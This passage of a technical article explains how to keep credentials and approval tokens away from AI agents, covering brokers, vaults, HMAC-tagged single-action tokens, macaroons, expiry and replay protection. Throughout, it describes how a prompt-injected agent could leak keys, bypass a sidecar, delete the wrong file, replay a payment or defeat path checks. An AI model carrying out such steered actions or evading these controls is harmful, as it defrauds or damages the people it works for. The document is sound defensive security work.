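The simplest place for a broker is next to the agent, as a separate process on the same computer. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) built a prototype like this in *CapSeal*. The agent registers a session, then asks for permission for a specific action, such as sending POST requests to one path on one host with a named key. If the policy allows it, the broker returns a handle, an identifier that works only within that session.

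Each time the agent uses the handle, the broker checks that the handle hasn't expired and has uses left, and that the request doesn't repeat an earlier one. It can also compare the body of the request with a fixed template. The bookkeeper's firm could use a template that allows only a payee, an amount and an invoice number, and the broker would reject a request containing anything else. The broker gets the identity of the connecting process from the operating system, so a program can't impersonate the agent just by identifying itself as the agent.

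CapSeal also covers SSH, the usual protocol for running commands on a remote computer. SSH users often keep their private key in a helper program that signs login requests. Jin and colleagues decided against giving the agent access to such a helper because, although the agent would never see the key, it could get a signature for any login and would be hard to restrict afterwards. Instead, their broker runs the approved command.

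The researchers measured CapSeal against two systems that gave the agent its secrets directly. Scripts with fixed prompts drove the trials.

| Measurement | Systems with direct secrets | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| API key disclosed over HTTP | 100% | 0% |
| SSH key disclosed | 0% | 0% |
| Credential used outside its permitted scope | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate requests completed | 100% | 100% |

The systems differ only in the first row, and the design nearly guarantees that difference, because an agent can't print a key it doesn't have. Out-of-scope use never succeeded on any system, so the trials don't show that CapSeal's policy checks stopped anything the other systems would have allowed.

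The speed measurements are more informative. In a separate comparison with requests sent without the broker, the broker added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to an HTTP request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command. A model call typically takes hundreds of milliseconds or more, so the bookkeeper wouldn't notice the added time. These tests used local servers, and a broker on another machine would add network delay.

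CapSeal's protection ends if an attacker gains administrator rights on the machine, because an administrator can read the broker's memory. Jin and colleagues exclude this case from their threat model. Containers don't remove the problem, because those on the same computer normally share its kernel, the core of the operating system. Infisical warns that one exploitable flaw in the kernel would break the separation, and advises running the broker on a separate host.

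Maiti's design puts the broker in a sidecar, a second container that runs alongside the agent's. Kubernetes, the container manager, groups the two in a pod. The agent sends its request to a local port, and the sidecar adds the key and forwards the request. The sidecar also limits the rate, size and destination of requests. The agent runs under gVisor, a layer that intercepts a program's calls to the operating system, so an attacker would have to get through gVisor before attacking the shared kernel.

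Network rules restrict each pod to a short list of destinations, but Kubernetes normally applies them to the whole pod, so the agent's container can reach the same destinations as the sidecar. A steered agent could skip the sidecar and contact an allowed service directly. It wouldn't have the firm's key, but it could use one supplied by the attacker, and the sidecar's limits wouldn't apply. Putting the broker in a separate pod would allow a rule that lets the agent reach only the broker.

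Maiti reports no measurements of the sidecar. He presents the whole architecture as deployed and reports on 90 days of operation, but also lists the Kubernetes version with sidecars as the current migration target. The newest machines in the reported fleet still kept their credentials in a file with restricted permissions. The results therefore show that the audit found exposed keys and that the company fixed the most serious cases, but they don't show that the sidecar kept any secret.

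### Brokers outside the sandbox

Anthropic rebuilt Managed Agents so that the harness runs outside the container and calls the container like any other tool. The container now holds only Claude's code and files. Anthropic describes two ways to keep credentials out of reach. A developer can attach access to a resource, such as a code repository that the service connects during set-up. Otherwise, the credential stays in a vault outside the sandbox.

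The vault first served tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside services. Claude calls the tool through a proxy, which receives a token for the session, uses it to look up the right credential in the vault, and calls the service. Even the harness never has the credential, so a bug in the program that assembles the context can't put the credential there.

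Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) adds that the vault uses envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the credential and a second key encrypts the first. The proxy needs a signed request token to retrieve a credential. This resembles the check that the bookkeeper's firm wants for payments, but it controls who may fetch a credential rather than which payment the agent may make.

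At first, the service had no safe way to give a key to a command-line program in the sandbox. A third-party copy of the developer reference *Managed Agents* recommends that the developer's own application make the calls that need the key and return the result. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* later announced environment variables in vaults, which use the placeholders described above.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, keeps credentials in the keychain, the host computer's password store. Claude's code runs in a virtual machine that can access only the user's selected folder and a settings folder on the host. Each session, the virtual machine receives a token with reduced permissions. Anthropic can revoke this token without revoking the user's own.

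The harness originally ran inside the virtual machine too. Whenever the machine failed to start, Cowork became unusable, so Anthropic moved the harness to the host and left only code execution inside. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still restricts the code's access to files and the network.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, the programs that connect Claude to other software on the computer, onto the host. It treats them like any other software a user chooses to install, so they can have access to files and credentials that Claude's code can't access. If a server offers a tool that reads arbitrary files, a steered agent could use it to read a credential file on the host without escaping the virtual machine. A firm that uses Cowork needs to check each server.

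Anthropic reports that the new Managed Agents design cut the median wait for the first piece of output by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile by more than 90%. Its published figures don't measure whether code in the sandbox can find a credential. The account of Cowork's keychain and session token likewise describes the design, without test results.

### Can sandboxed code read a token in a git remote?

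According to *Scaling Managed Agents*, the service uses a code repository's access token to copy the repository into the sandbox, then configures the local git remote to use that token. Git is the standard program for tracking changes to code, and a remote is the address it uses to exchange those changes with a server such as GitHub. The agent can therefore send and receive changes without handling the token itself.

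Taken literally, this would not keep the token secret. Git stores the address of a remote in a plain text file inside the local copy of the repository, so any program with access to that copy could read a token contained in the address. The agent would not normally need to open the file, but a prompt injection could cause it to do so.

A different page of the same third-party copy, also titled *Managed Agents*, describes a safer arrangement in which the token never enters the container. Git's requests to the server go through a proxy on Anthropic's side, which adds the token after they leave the sandbox. *The evolution of agentic surfaces* is consistent with this, since it lists repository tokens among the credentials in the vault. "Wired into the local git remote" may then just mean that the remote points to the proxy.

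The service probably uses the proxy now, but Anthropic's official documentation doesn't confirm this, and the clearest description comes from a copy that Anthropic doesn't host. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* states that API responses don't repeat the token, which is a different guarantee. It also recommends granting the minimum permissions and explains how to replace the token during a session.

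A developer can check this by starting a session with a temporary token for an empty test repository, then searching the sandbox's files, environment variables and git settings for that exact token. Finding it would prove that the design leaks, while an empty search would be reassuring but might have missed an encoded copy. With either arrangement, a steered agent can still push changes to any repository for which the token has write permission.

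### The Corvic test

Kenney and colleagues, who described how a pasted key spreads, have published a test of this kind. They work for Corvic AI and tested their employer's product, Corvic Security Vault. Code in the vault's sandbox receives a list of connectors, each representing one outside service. When the code sends a request to a service's address, the vault adds the credential.

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues ran two experiments from inside the sandbox. The first used a connector for FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the second used a connector for GitHub. The team set the expected result of each of the 16 probes in advance. The probes fell into seven groups, which the team calls control domains.

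| Control domain | Probes | What the team wanted to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Host-bound injection | 5 | The vault adds the key only for the connector's own service |
| Process environment | 2 | The environment variables contain no key |
| Files | 2 | The usual credential files and folders don't exist |
| Disclosure to other services | 2 | Unrelated services receive no key |
| Visibility to the code | 2 | The code can't see the key in its own request |
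| Cloud metadata | 2 | The sandbox can't obtain a cloud credential |
| Authorised use | 1 | A legitimate request succeeds |

All 16 probes gave the expected result. The code's request to GitHub contained no authorisation header, yet GitHub returned the account's details, so the vault must have added the credential after the code sent the request. Three echo services, which send back whatever they receive, returned no credential. A request to OpenAI's API failed for lack of authentication even with the GitHub connector attached. The metadata services of Google's and Amazon's clouds did not answer requests within six seconds.

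The successful GitHub request is important because a sandbox with no network connection, or a vault that never used its keys, would also pass every test for leaks. The request showed that the credential worked, which ruled out both explanations for the results of that experiment.

The FRED connector failed because its settings put the key in an authorisation header, while FRED expects it as a parameter in the web address. The service returned a missing-key error, but nothing leaked. The team scored whether connectors worked separately from the security probes, so this failure isn't among the 16. However, it leaves the GitHub experiment as the only one that showed a key in use while hidden. At the bookkeeper's firm, a wrong setting like this would stop all payments until someone corrected it, which might tempt her to paste the key into the chat again.

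Kenney and colleagues don't claim a general pass rate. They chose the probes themselves, had no random sample and didn't repeat trials to measure variation. They searched for known key formats and could have missed keys in others. They didn't test redirects or a compromised destination, verify how the vault encrypts stored credentials, or use a model as an attacker. They think the most valuable next step is to run a standard prompt-injection benchmark against an agent that uses the vault. Tests by an outside team with permission to attack the product would add even more, because the present results come from people who knew the design and had an interest in its success.

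### Where the signing key belongs

The bookkeeper's firm still has to keep the signing key somewhere. The agent never needs this key, so the sandbox needs no placeholder for it and no broker has to use it on the agent's behalf.

A placeholder wouldn't work for an HMAC key. A proxy can insert the bank's key at the last moment because the bank expects the key itself in the request. An HMAC key is never sent with the message and is only used to compute the tag. If code in the sandbox computed the tag from a placeholder, the tag would be wrong, and swapping in the real key later wouldn't fix it. *Authenticate with vaults* mentions this limit for Amazon's request signatures, which are based on HMAC. A program that needs a tag must either have the real key or request the tag from another program that has it.

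If an agent can read the signing key, an attacker who steers it can forge an approval for any payment. The coding agent used by the firm's developer may be more likely to leak the key than the bookkeeper's own agent. If the key is in the project's configuration file, a coding agent fixing a bug in the verifier might open that file to understand the program, which would put the key in its context window. Running a test that prints the program's settings would do the same. The developer can avoid this by giving the coding agent a separate test key and keeping the real one on the machines that run the issuer and the verifier.

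If the issuer and verifier run on the same machine as the agent, they need separate user accounts, and the key must be stored in a file that only those accounts can open. As with CapSeal, an attacker with administrator rights can still read everything. Running both programs on another machine avoids this weakness, provided the agent's sandbox can reach only the functions it needs.

Where the verifier sits matters as much as where the key is kept. If the broker accepts payment requests straight from the agent, a steered agent will bypass the verifier and nothing will check the tag. The broker, which adds the bank key, must therefore check the tag itself or accept payment requests only from the verifier.

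The strongest protection is a key service that computes tags but never releases the key. This can be a hardware security module (a device built to resist key extraction) or a cloud service that offers the same function. An intruder who takes over the issuer can request tags while they have access, but can't steal the key to forge tags later.

Jin and colleagues point out that such services rely on the calling program being trustworthy. If the agent can call the tagging function, an attacker can get it to request a valid tag for a fraudulent payment. The service must therefore accept tagging requests only from the issuer, and the issuer must send one only after the bookkeeper has approved the payment.

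A key service can also prevent the verifier from creating tags. Amazon's key management service has separate operations for generating and verifying tags, and an administrator can allow each program only the one it needs. An intruder on the verifier could then check tags but not forge them. But every check requires a call to the service, so payments stop if the service is unavailable.

The bank key can't have this protection as long as the bank expects the key itself in every request. Some program has to hold the key in readable form, at least while it sends the payment.

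## Issuing and checking a token for one action

The bookkeeper also asked her agent to delete the duplicate invoices. Deleting them doesn't involve the bank key, but it needs the same protection as a payment, because an injected email could make the agent delete something else. The firm puts a verifier in front of the delete function on its file server, so no file can be deleted without a token.

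### One deletion from start to finish

The agent finds a duplicate and proposes calling delete_file with the path /shared/invoices/inv-1041-copy.pdf. The harness holds the call and sends the proposal to the approval page, which shows the bookkeeper the tool and the full path. She clicks "Approve", and the issuer behind the page writes a record.

| Field | Value | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
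| Token identifier | 8c41f0 | No earlier call has used this token |
| Session | s-58 | The call comes from this session |
| Tool | delete_file | The call names this tool |
| Arguments | path: /shared/invoices/inv-1041-copy.pdf | The call has exactly these arguments |
| Issue time | 09:30 | This time is not in the future |
| Expiry | 09:35 | This time has not passed |
| Issuer | approval-page | This issuer may approve deletions |

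The tokens in Leong's sandbox have the same fields, except that they omit the session and contain a permitted folder instead of exact arguments. In the pseudocode below, K is the signing key and "encode" turns a record into bytes.

```
issue(session, tool, args):
    record = { id: new_random_id(), session, tool, args,
               issued: now(), expires: now() + 5 minutes,
               issuer: "approval-page" }
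    bytes = encode(record)
    return bytes, HMAC(K, bytes)

check(bytes, tag, call, connection):
    refuse unless same_tag(HMAC(K, bytes), tag)
    record = decode(bytes)
    refuse unless record.issuer may approve record.tool
    refuse unless record.session == connection.session
    refuse unless record.tool == call.tool
    refuse unless record.args == call.args
    refuse unless record.issued <= now() < record.expires
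    refuse unless mark_as_used(record.id)
    run(record.tool, record.args)
```

The verifier checks the tag first because an attacker could have written any of the fields until the tag is verified. It takes the session from the network connection because the model could write any session name into its call. In the last line, it runs the action with the arguments from the record rather than those from the call. The two sets are equal by then, but using the record would reduce the harm from a bug later introduced into the comparison.

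Suppose the agent now reads an email with a hidden request to delete the firm's ledger. It calls delete_file with the path /shared/ledger.xlsx and attaches the genuine token. The tag matches because the record is unchanged, but the path in the call differs from the path in the record, so the verifier rejects the call. If the agent also writes the ledger's path into the record, the paths match but the tag no longer does, and the verifier still rejects the call.

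A developer can easily forget to compare the token with the call, since every legitimate deletion works without that check. In the first version of Leong's own test, the verifier compared the token with a fixed string instead of the path in the model's call, so it could not have detected a changed path. The later version reads the path from the call.

### Approving a tool, a folder or a file

Some approval systems record only that the user approved a tool. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which a user, Alice, approves sending a reply. Her approval allows the next call to the Send tool, whatever its arguments. An injected call comes first and sends her private data to the attacker. This uses up the approval, so the system then blocks Alice's real reply. If she approves the exact arguments instead, the injected call goes through only if it would send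 the reply she approved.

Products commonly ask for approval of the tool rather than the literal command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists LangChain's interrupt function and ChatGPT Actions as examples.

Even when the approval screen shows the arguments, the program may run different ones. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) compares the approval features of agent frameworks. Of the eight where it could measure whether the approval was tied to what the user saw, three passed, one passed partially and four failed. OpenAI's Agents SDK rejects a resumed run if the arguments have changed. LangGraph and Agno run whatever arguments are in the saved state when the run resumes, so someone who can edit that state can replace the path after the user approves it. An attacker who can only send emails normally can't edit the state. The comparison covers only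 each framework's documented feature, and a developer could add a stricter check.

Approving exact arguments one at a time gets tedious when the agent finds 200 duplicates. The bookkeeper could instead approve a scope, such as any file in /shared/invoices/duplicates, but then the verifier has to check whether each path is inside that folder. Comparing the beginning of the path isn't enough, because the path may contain "..", which leads to the parent folder, or pass through a symbolic link, a file system entry that points somewhere else. The verifier has to resolve both before comparing, as Leong's later version does. A safer compromise is a page that lists all 200 paths and issues a token for exactly that list.

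Even an exact path specifies only a location, so the file there can change after approval. If the agent can move files, an injection could make it move the ledger to the approved path and then make the approved call, which would pass every check in the pseudocode. To prevent this, the issuer can add a hash of the file's contents to the arguments, and the verifier can hash the file again just before deleting it and confirm that the hashes match.

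### Who may issue a token

An approval page gives the best evidence that a person wanted the action, provided the agent can't operate the page. The page must also take its text from the record. If it shows a summary written by the model, such as "Delete duplicate invoice", an attacker who steers the model controls what the bookkeeper reads.

A policy engine, a program that applies rules written in advance, can issue tokens without interrupting her. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system in which a policy engine issues each token and a separate gateway checks it. The system uses public-key signatures instead of HMAC tags, but an HMAC version could apply the same rules. In the paper's example policy for a bank, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. To get it, the agent must already have a valid token for reading the balance.

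The agent also has to declare an intent, such as "pay_bill", which the engine checks against a list. This does little against an attacker, because a steered agent can declare a permitted intent. The rule about where arguments come from is more useful. The policy names trusted sources, such as the user's request, and untrusted ones, such as a document's text. If the payee's account appears only in untrusted text, the engine does not issue the token.

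For the bookkeeper, that rule would block the attacker's account and every genuine supplier whose account number arrives by email. The firm would need a trusted list of suppliers, and somebody would have to check each new entry. Deletions raise a similar question because the agent learns file names from a tool's output, so the policy's author has to decide whether a folder listing counts as trusted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that their system can't compensate for a wrong decision.

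With AgentCap, no injection attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 in either of two standard test sets, which contain 949 and 1,054 cases, but each result comes from a single run.

AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% with every refusal. After three refusals in a row the score is 0.274, below the limit of 0.3, and the engine revokes all of the agent's tokens. This stops an attacker from probing the policy for gaps, but an email that provokes three bad requests can probably also disable the bookkeeper's agent.

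The harness is the easiest place to put the issuer, since every tool call already passes through it. But if the harness computes a tag for every call the model proposes, calls caused by prompt injection get valid tags too. A tag then shows only that the request passed through the harness, not that anyone approved it.

### AttestMCP

Evidence of the route does have a use, for example when several programs can send requests to the same tool. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, describes a scheme of this kind called AttestMCP. It adds a tag to every tool call that an agent makes through MCP:

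HMAC(*K*_session, session_id ‖ tool_id ‖ hash(args))

The key *K*_session belongs to one connection, and the program that manages the connection keeps the key outside the context window. The formula's other inputs are the session, the tool and a hash of the arguments. A malicious MCP server without the key can't forge a call in the agent's name. But if that server's output leads the agent to make a harmful call, the call still gets a valid tag. Maloyan acknowledges this and relies on a second mechanism to limit such calls.

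That mechanism is a permission table, which lists the tools the agent may call in the session and the arguments it may use. The program builds the table before the agent reads anything from outside, and the agent can't extend it. After checking the tag, the verifier looks up the tool and compares the arguments with the table. This limits what an injection can do. But nobody knows which invoices are duplicates until the agent has searched the folder, so the bookkeeper's table would have to allow deletions in the whole folder. The approval page comes after the search, so it can issue a token for one file.

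*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, January 2026) introduced AttestMCP as an extension to MCP. In that version, messages contain a server identifier, a timestamp, a nonce (a value used only once) and an HMAC tag, but the paper doesn't define exactly which bytes the tag covers. The formula with the session, the tool and the argument hash came later, in the October thesis. It leaves out the timestamp and the nonce, and the thesis treats protection against repeated messages as a separate mechanism. Protecting a permission with a cryptographic tag is a much older idea. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) traces its scheme back to work on Amoeba, an operating system from the 1980s.

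Maloyan and Namiot report that AttestMCP reduced attack success from 52.8% to 12.4% across 847 scenarios, and the thesis gives almost the same figures. The HMAC tag can't explain most of this reduction, because a call triggered by an injection still gets a valid tag. AttestMCP also limits passing data between servers, and the researchers assumed that users read each permission request carefully.

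One of the January figures, the 8.7% success rate for attacks across servers under AttestMCP, is also hard to interpret. By default, AttestMCP asks the user before data passes from one server to another. In a separate comparison of isolation settings, however, these attacks succeeded 31.7% of the time with this setting and 8.7% with a complete ban. The AttestMCP result may therefore come from a complete ban, under which agents completed only 61.8% of their tasks, compared with 94.2% without any limits.

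### Why the exact bytes matter

The symbol ‖ in the AttestMCP formula hides a detail that a programmer could get wrong. Joining "ab" and "c" gives the same bytes as joining "a" and "bc". Suppose one session has the name "7" and another "7un", and the server offers the tools "delete_file" and "undelete_file". Then

"7" ‖ "undelete_file" = "7un" ‖ "delete_file".

If both sessions used the same key, a tag for restoring a file in the first session would also be valid for deleting it in the second. AttestMCP gives each connection its own key, which makes this mix-up unlikely, but the firm's issuer uses one key for everything.

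The usual solution is to write each field's length in front of it. The two strings then become "1:7" followed by "13:undelete_file", and "3:7un" followed by "11:delete_file", so they no longer match. Maloyan specifies length prefixes for this reason. The argument hash at the end always has the same length, so only the boundary between session and tool was ambiguous.

The arguments cause the opposite problem, in which one meaning has several byte forms. Programs usually write arguments in JSON, a text format made of names and values. These two lines mean the same:

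```
{"path": "/shared/a.pdf", "permanent": false}
{"permanent":false,"path":"/shared/a.pdf"}
```

The two forms have completely different hashes, so a verifier that receives the second form would refuse a deletion that the bookkeeper approved in the first. A canonical encoding prevents this by allowing only one byte form for each message. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a proposed standard for approving agent actions, uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which sorts the names, removes optional spaces and writes every number in one fixed way. The issuer and verifier then get the same bytes even if different programs wrote the JSON.

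The scheme does not change the characters inside a value, and Unicode has two valid encodings for a letter such as "é", so two file names can look identical on the approval page but differ in their bytes. The issuer should copy the path from the file server and never retype or reformat it.

Two programs can also read the same JSON differently. If "path" appears twice in a record, some programs use the first value and others the last, so the approval page might show one file while the server deletes another. The verifier should reject such a record. Leong didn't test how his design handles such differences.

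The code in *Securing Agentic Workflows*, a blog post by the developer Badri C, has both problems in mild form. It joins the tool name, the arguments, a nonce and the time with colons, and converts the arguments to text with JavaScript's ordinary JSON function. A colon in a tool name could make it unclear where the name ends, though developers choose those names and attackers usually can't. The order of the arguments is more likely to cause trouble. The code saves the arguments in a database and computes the tag again later, and some databases return the argument names in a different order, which would make a genuine approval fail. One good safeguard is that the server keeps the original call and runs that after the user confirms, so a tampered browser can't supply new arguments.

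The firm can avoid part of the problem by sending the record as the exact bytes that the issuer tagged, as the pseudocode does. The verifier computes the tag over those bytes before parsing them, so it needs a canonical form only to compare the arguments in the record with those in the call.

Each record should also begin with a field that states its type, such as "deletion approval, version 1". Then, if the firm uses the same key to tag payments, deletions and notes in the agent's memory, a tag for one type of record will not be valid for another. Leong gets the same effect by using separate random keys for tokens and memory records.

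### Where the token travels

Leong describes two designs, one that shows the token to the model and one that doesn't. In the first, the harness puts the token into the system prompt and tells the model that high-risk tools require one. Leong calls this instruction advisory, and the protection comes from a check outside the model when the tool runs. In the second, the runtime (the program that executes tool calls) gets the token before the model starts and never shows it to the model. When the model calls the delete function, the runtime reads the path from the call and compares it with the token.

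If the context window leaks in the first design, the token leaks with it. The attacker doesn't get the signing key, so they can't approve anything new. But anyone who has a valid token can use it for any action within its scope until it expires or is used up. If the token covers only the bookkeeper's single duplicate, the attacker could delete a file she wanted to delete anyway. A token for the whole invoice folder would be far more useful to them. If the verifier takes the session from the connection, checking it makes the token harder to use from another machine.

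The same leak in the second design reveals the file names and the bookkeeper's request, but nothing the verifier would accept. This design is also more reliable, because a model that has to copy a 64-character tag may get a character wrong.

Neither design stops a steered agent from using a token for a call that the token permits. But hiding the token protects it from theft, which is reason enough for the firm to choose the second design. The runtime should keep the token outside the sandbox, as with the keys.

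### Macaroons

Suppose an agent wants a second agent to compare the September files, which only requires reading one subfolder of /shared/invoices. The first agent's harness holds a token that allows reading and deleting in /shared/invoices. If this is an ordinary token, the harness has to ask the issuer for a narrower one, because any change to the token's record invalidates the tag.

Birgisson and colleagues designed macaroons so that the holder can narrow a token without contacting the issuer. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and one tag. The issuer starts with its secret key *K* and the identifier:

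tag₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

The harness receives tag₀. To prepare the helper's token, it adds two caveats and each time uses the previous tag as the key:

tag₁ = HMAC(tag₀, "folder = /shared/invoices/2026-09")

tag₂ = HMAC(tag₁, "operation = read")

The helper receives the identifier, both caveats and tag₂, but not the earlier tags. The file server has *K*, so it can recompute the whole chain and compare the last value with tag₂. It then checks that the helper's call satisfies both caveats.

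To remove "operation = read", the helper would need tag₁, which was the key for the last step, and nobody can feasibly work out an HMAC key from its output. Adding "operation = delete" doesn't help either, because a call must satisfy every caveat and no call can be both a read and a deletion. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally defines these security properties and analyses several constructions.

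The harness still has tag₀, so the caveats protect the files from the helper but not from the main agent. Ordinary code in the harness should add the caveats by a fixed rule, because if the main model chooses them, a prompt injection can make it choose none.

Choosing good caveats automatically is difficult. *CAPMAS* (2026), a design that uses macaroons for groups of agents, compares the user's ordinary-language request with descriptions of the available permissions and selects the most relevant ones. *CAPMAS* concedes that no method can find the minimal permissions for every request. HMAC prevents the helper from removing caveats, but it doesn't add any that the selection missed.

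A macaroon can also require proof from another service. The issuer could give the agent a macaroon for deletions with the caveat that the approval page must agree. After the bookkeeper clicks, the page would issue a second macaroon with the exact path and a short time limit as caveats, and the file server would check the two together. The page uses a separate key, which the file server can recover from the first macaroon, so an intruder on the approval page wouldn't get *K*.

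Other designs give up some of this flexibility. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker of about 160 lines of Python that uses macaroon-style tokens but handles every handover itself. It ties each token to one agent's identity, so a stolen copy doesn't work for another agent. The broker blocked all four kinds of attack that succeeded against an ordinary set-up, though the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves and the checks follow fixed rules. In AgentCap, an agent can pass on a token with a shorter lifetime or fewer calls, but it can't change the action or the resource. The harness therefore couldn't use it to narrow access from the whole invoice folder to September's invoices.

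As with any HMAC tag, anyone who can check a macaroon can also create one, including one without caveats. If many services must check the same token, the firm could use Biscuit tokens instead, which *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes as a chain of blocks with public-key signatures.

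## Expiry, replay protection and key rotation

The bookkeeper approves a $900 payment to a supplier, and the agent makes it. A minute later, the agent reads an email from the supplier with a hidden request to make the same payment again. The runtime still holds the token, the arguments match and the tag is genuine, so a verifier that checked nothing else would approve the second payment. This is a replay, in which someone presents a genuine token again after its intended use.

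"Rotating tokens" may sound like the remedy, but the phrase can mean three different things, and each limits a different attack.

| What changes | How often | Attack it limits |
|---|---|---|
| The whole token | With every approved action | Using one approval for several actions |
| The tag, because it depends on the time | For example, every 30 seconds | Using a copied token later |
| The signing key | On a schedule or after a suspected leak | Forging tokens with a stolen key |

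The firm already issues a new token for each action. This helps only if the verifier also rejects old tokens, which requires a clock and a list of used tokens.

### Expiry times and clocks

Each of the firm's tokens expires five minutes after approval. The tag protects the expiry time from changes, but the verifier still has to compare that time with its clock. The cloud software OpenStack once lacked a similar check. According to a description of the fix on the bug tracker Launchpad, OpenStack checked the signature on certain requests but not the timestamp that the signature covered, so anyone who captured such a request could repeat it indefinitely. The developers added a time limit and wanted it in every supported version, even though it changed the default behaviour.

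AWS refuses most requests that arrive more than five minutes after their timestamp. Packt's *signing aws api requests manually* points out that an attacker who intercepts a request can still repeat it within those five minutes.

The issuer's and verifier's clocks rarely agree exactly. If the issuer's clock is two seconds ahead, a token that arrives immediately has a timestamp later than the verifier's current time, and the firm's pseudocode would reject it. A verifier can allow for a small difference. Leong's sandbox accepts records up to 300 seconds old and up to 5 seconds ahead of its own clock, so a record stays acceptable for at most 305 seconds.

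An earlier version of that code had no limit on future dates. It calculated

age = current time − time in the record

and rejected the record if the age was more than 300 seconds. Leong tested it with a record dated 600 seconds ahead. The age came out as −600, which is less than 300, so the record passed. It would have stayed acceptable for 900 seconds, three times as long as intended. The corrected code also rejects any age below −5 seconds.

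Someone without the key couldn't have exploited this flaw, because changing the date invalidates the tag. Leong made the test record with the program's own key. But an issuer whose clock runs ten minutes fast would produce such records by accident, so a verifier's tests should include a record dated in the future as well as an expired one.

A short lifetime also causes some legitimate requests to fail. When Leong repeated part of the experiment, a few model calls stalled for about ten minutes, and some tokens expired before the model asked for the deletion. This affected at most two such requests in any set of trials. The bookkeeper would just have to approve the deletion again.

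### Tokens that change with the clock

A token can also expire without containing an expiry time. M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*, the specification that engineers know as RFC 6238, describe login codes that change every 30 seconds, like those in authenticator apps. The method divides time into numbered steps:

*T* = floor(*t* / 30)

*t* is the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and "floor" means rounding down. *T* is 1 at 59 seconds and 2 at 60 seconds. The app computes an HMAC tag over *T* and shortens it to a number a person can type. The server works out *T* from its own clock and repeats the calculation.

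These codes aren't tied to an action. If the firm used them for approvals, a code that the bookkeeper obtained for a deletion would also work for a payment. The tag therefore has to cover both the step and the action:

tag = HMAC(*K*, *T* ‖ action)

The action includes the session, the tool and the arguments in a canonical encoding. *T* has a fixed length in bytes, so it is always clear where it ends.

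A token from the last second of one step usually arrives during the next, so the verifier also has to try the previous value of *T*. M'Raihi and colleagues recommend allowing at most one step for network delay. Suppose the issuer creates the token *a* seconds into a step, and the verifier accepts the current step and *b* earlier ones. If their clocks agree, a copied token stays usable for

30(*b* + 1) − *a* seconds.

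If the bookkeeper approves a payment at 09:30:10, *a* is 10. With one earlier step allowed, the token works for 50 seconds, until 09:31:00. How long a token works depends on when in the step she clicks.

| Steps accepted | Shortest lifetime | Average | Longest lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current only | Almost 0 seconds | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Current and one earlier | Just over 30 seconds | 45 seconds | 60 seconds |
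| Current and two earlier | Just over 60 seconds | 75 seconds | 90 seconds |

M'Raihi and colleagues give 89 seconds as the maximum for two earlier steps because they count whole seconds.

The verifier may also accept one later step in case the issuer's clock runs fast. With accurate clocks this doesn't extend a token's life, because nobody has the later tag yet. But if the issuer's clock is 30 seconds fast, a token can work during the step before its own, its own step and the step after, for a total of 90 seconds.

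A replay is still possible during this time, so M'Raihi and colleagues require the verifier to refuse a code it has already accepted. But if the bookkeeper approves two identical payments within the same step, they have the same tag, and the verifier can't distinguish the second from a replay. She would have to wait for the next step unless the record included something that differs between the payments, such as an invoice number.

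An explicit expiry time suits the firm better than time steps because every token lasts the full five minutes regardless of when she clicks, and the firm can set a shorter limit for payments than for deletions. Time steps are more useful when there is no room for an expiry field, as in a code that someone has to type.

### Nonces and counters

The token also needs a nonce to stop the supplier's replay after one minute. The token identifier in the firm's record serves as the nonce. The verifier records the identifier of each token it accepts and refuses any later token with the same identifier.

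The verifier has to keep each identifier until the token expires, plus a few seconds for clock differences. After that it can delete the identifier, because the time check will reject any copy of the token. If it deleted the identifier of the $900 payment after one minute, the replay would work for the remaining four. Without expiry times, the verifier would have to keep every identifier forever. A service that accepts ten tokens a second and keeps each identifier for 305 seconds stores only about 3,050 at a time.

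Random identifiers also need to be long enough to make duplicates unlikely. The example identifier 8c41f0 has six hexadecimal digits, which allows only about 16.8 million values. Among 3,050 random identifiers of this length, there is roughly a 24% chance that at least two are the same. The verifier would then treat a genuine token as a replay. With 16 random bytes, the chance is negligible.

Leong tested single use by presenting each of 452 tokens again immediately after its first use. The program rejected all 452 repeats. The test ran within one process, so it doesn't show whether the list would survive a restart.

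The prototype also keeps its keys in memory, so a restart would presumably discard the old key along with the list, and old tokens would fail. The firm's signing key, however, survives a restart, so if the verifier loses its list, every unexpired token works again. To prevent this, the firm can store the list on disk, or the verifier can refuse all tokens dated before the restart, again with a few seconds added for clock differences. The second option is simpler, but the bookkeeper would have to repeat any approval the agent hadn't used yet.

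Two verifiers with separate lists of used tokens create a similar gap, because each will accept the same token once. They must share a list, or the issuer must name one verifier in each token.

A counter can replace the list. The issuer numbers its tokens, and the verifier stores only the last number it accepted. For memory records, Leong uses a counter in a separate module, which accepts a record only if it has the expected number. But tokens then have to arrive in order. If the agent abandons the action for token 41, a verifier that requires the next number will also refuse token 42 and everything after it. A verifier that accepts any higher number avoids this, but if the agent uses token 42 first, token 41 stops working. Agents often change the order of their steps or run several at once, so the list is the better choice for the firm.

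### Two requests at the same moment

A list of used identifiers can still fail if the verifier handles several requests at once. Suppose a steered agent sends the $900 payment twice, a millisecond apart. Because the verifier looks up the identifier before marking it as used, both requests can pass the lookup, and the verifier can make the payment twice.

| Time | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
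| 0 ms | Looks up the identifier and finds it unused | |
| 1 ms | | Looks up the identifier and finds it unused |
| 2 ms | Marks it as used | |
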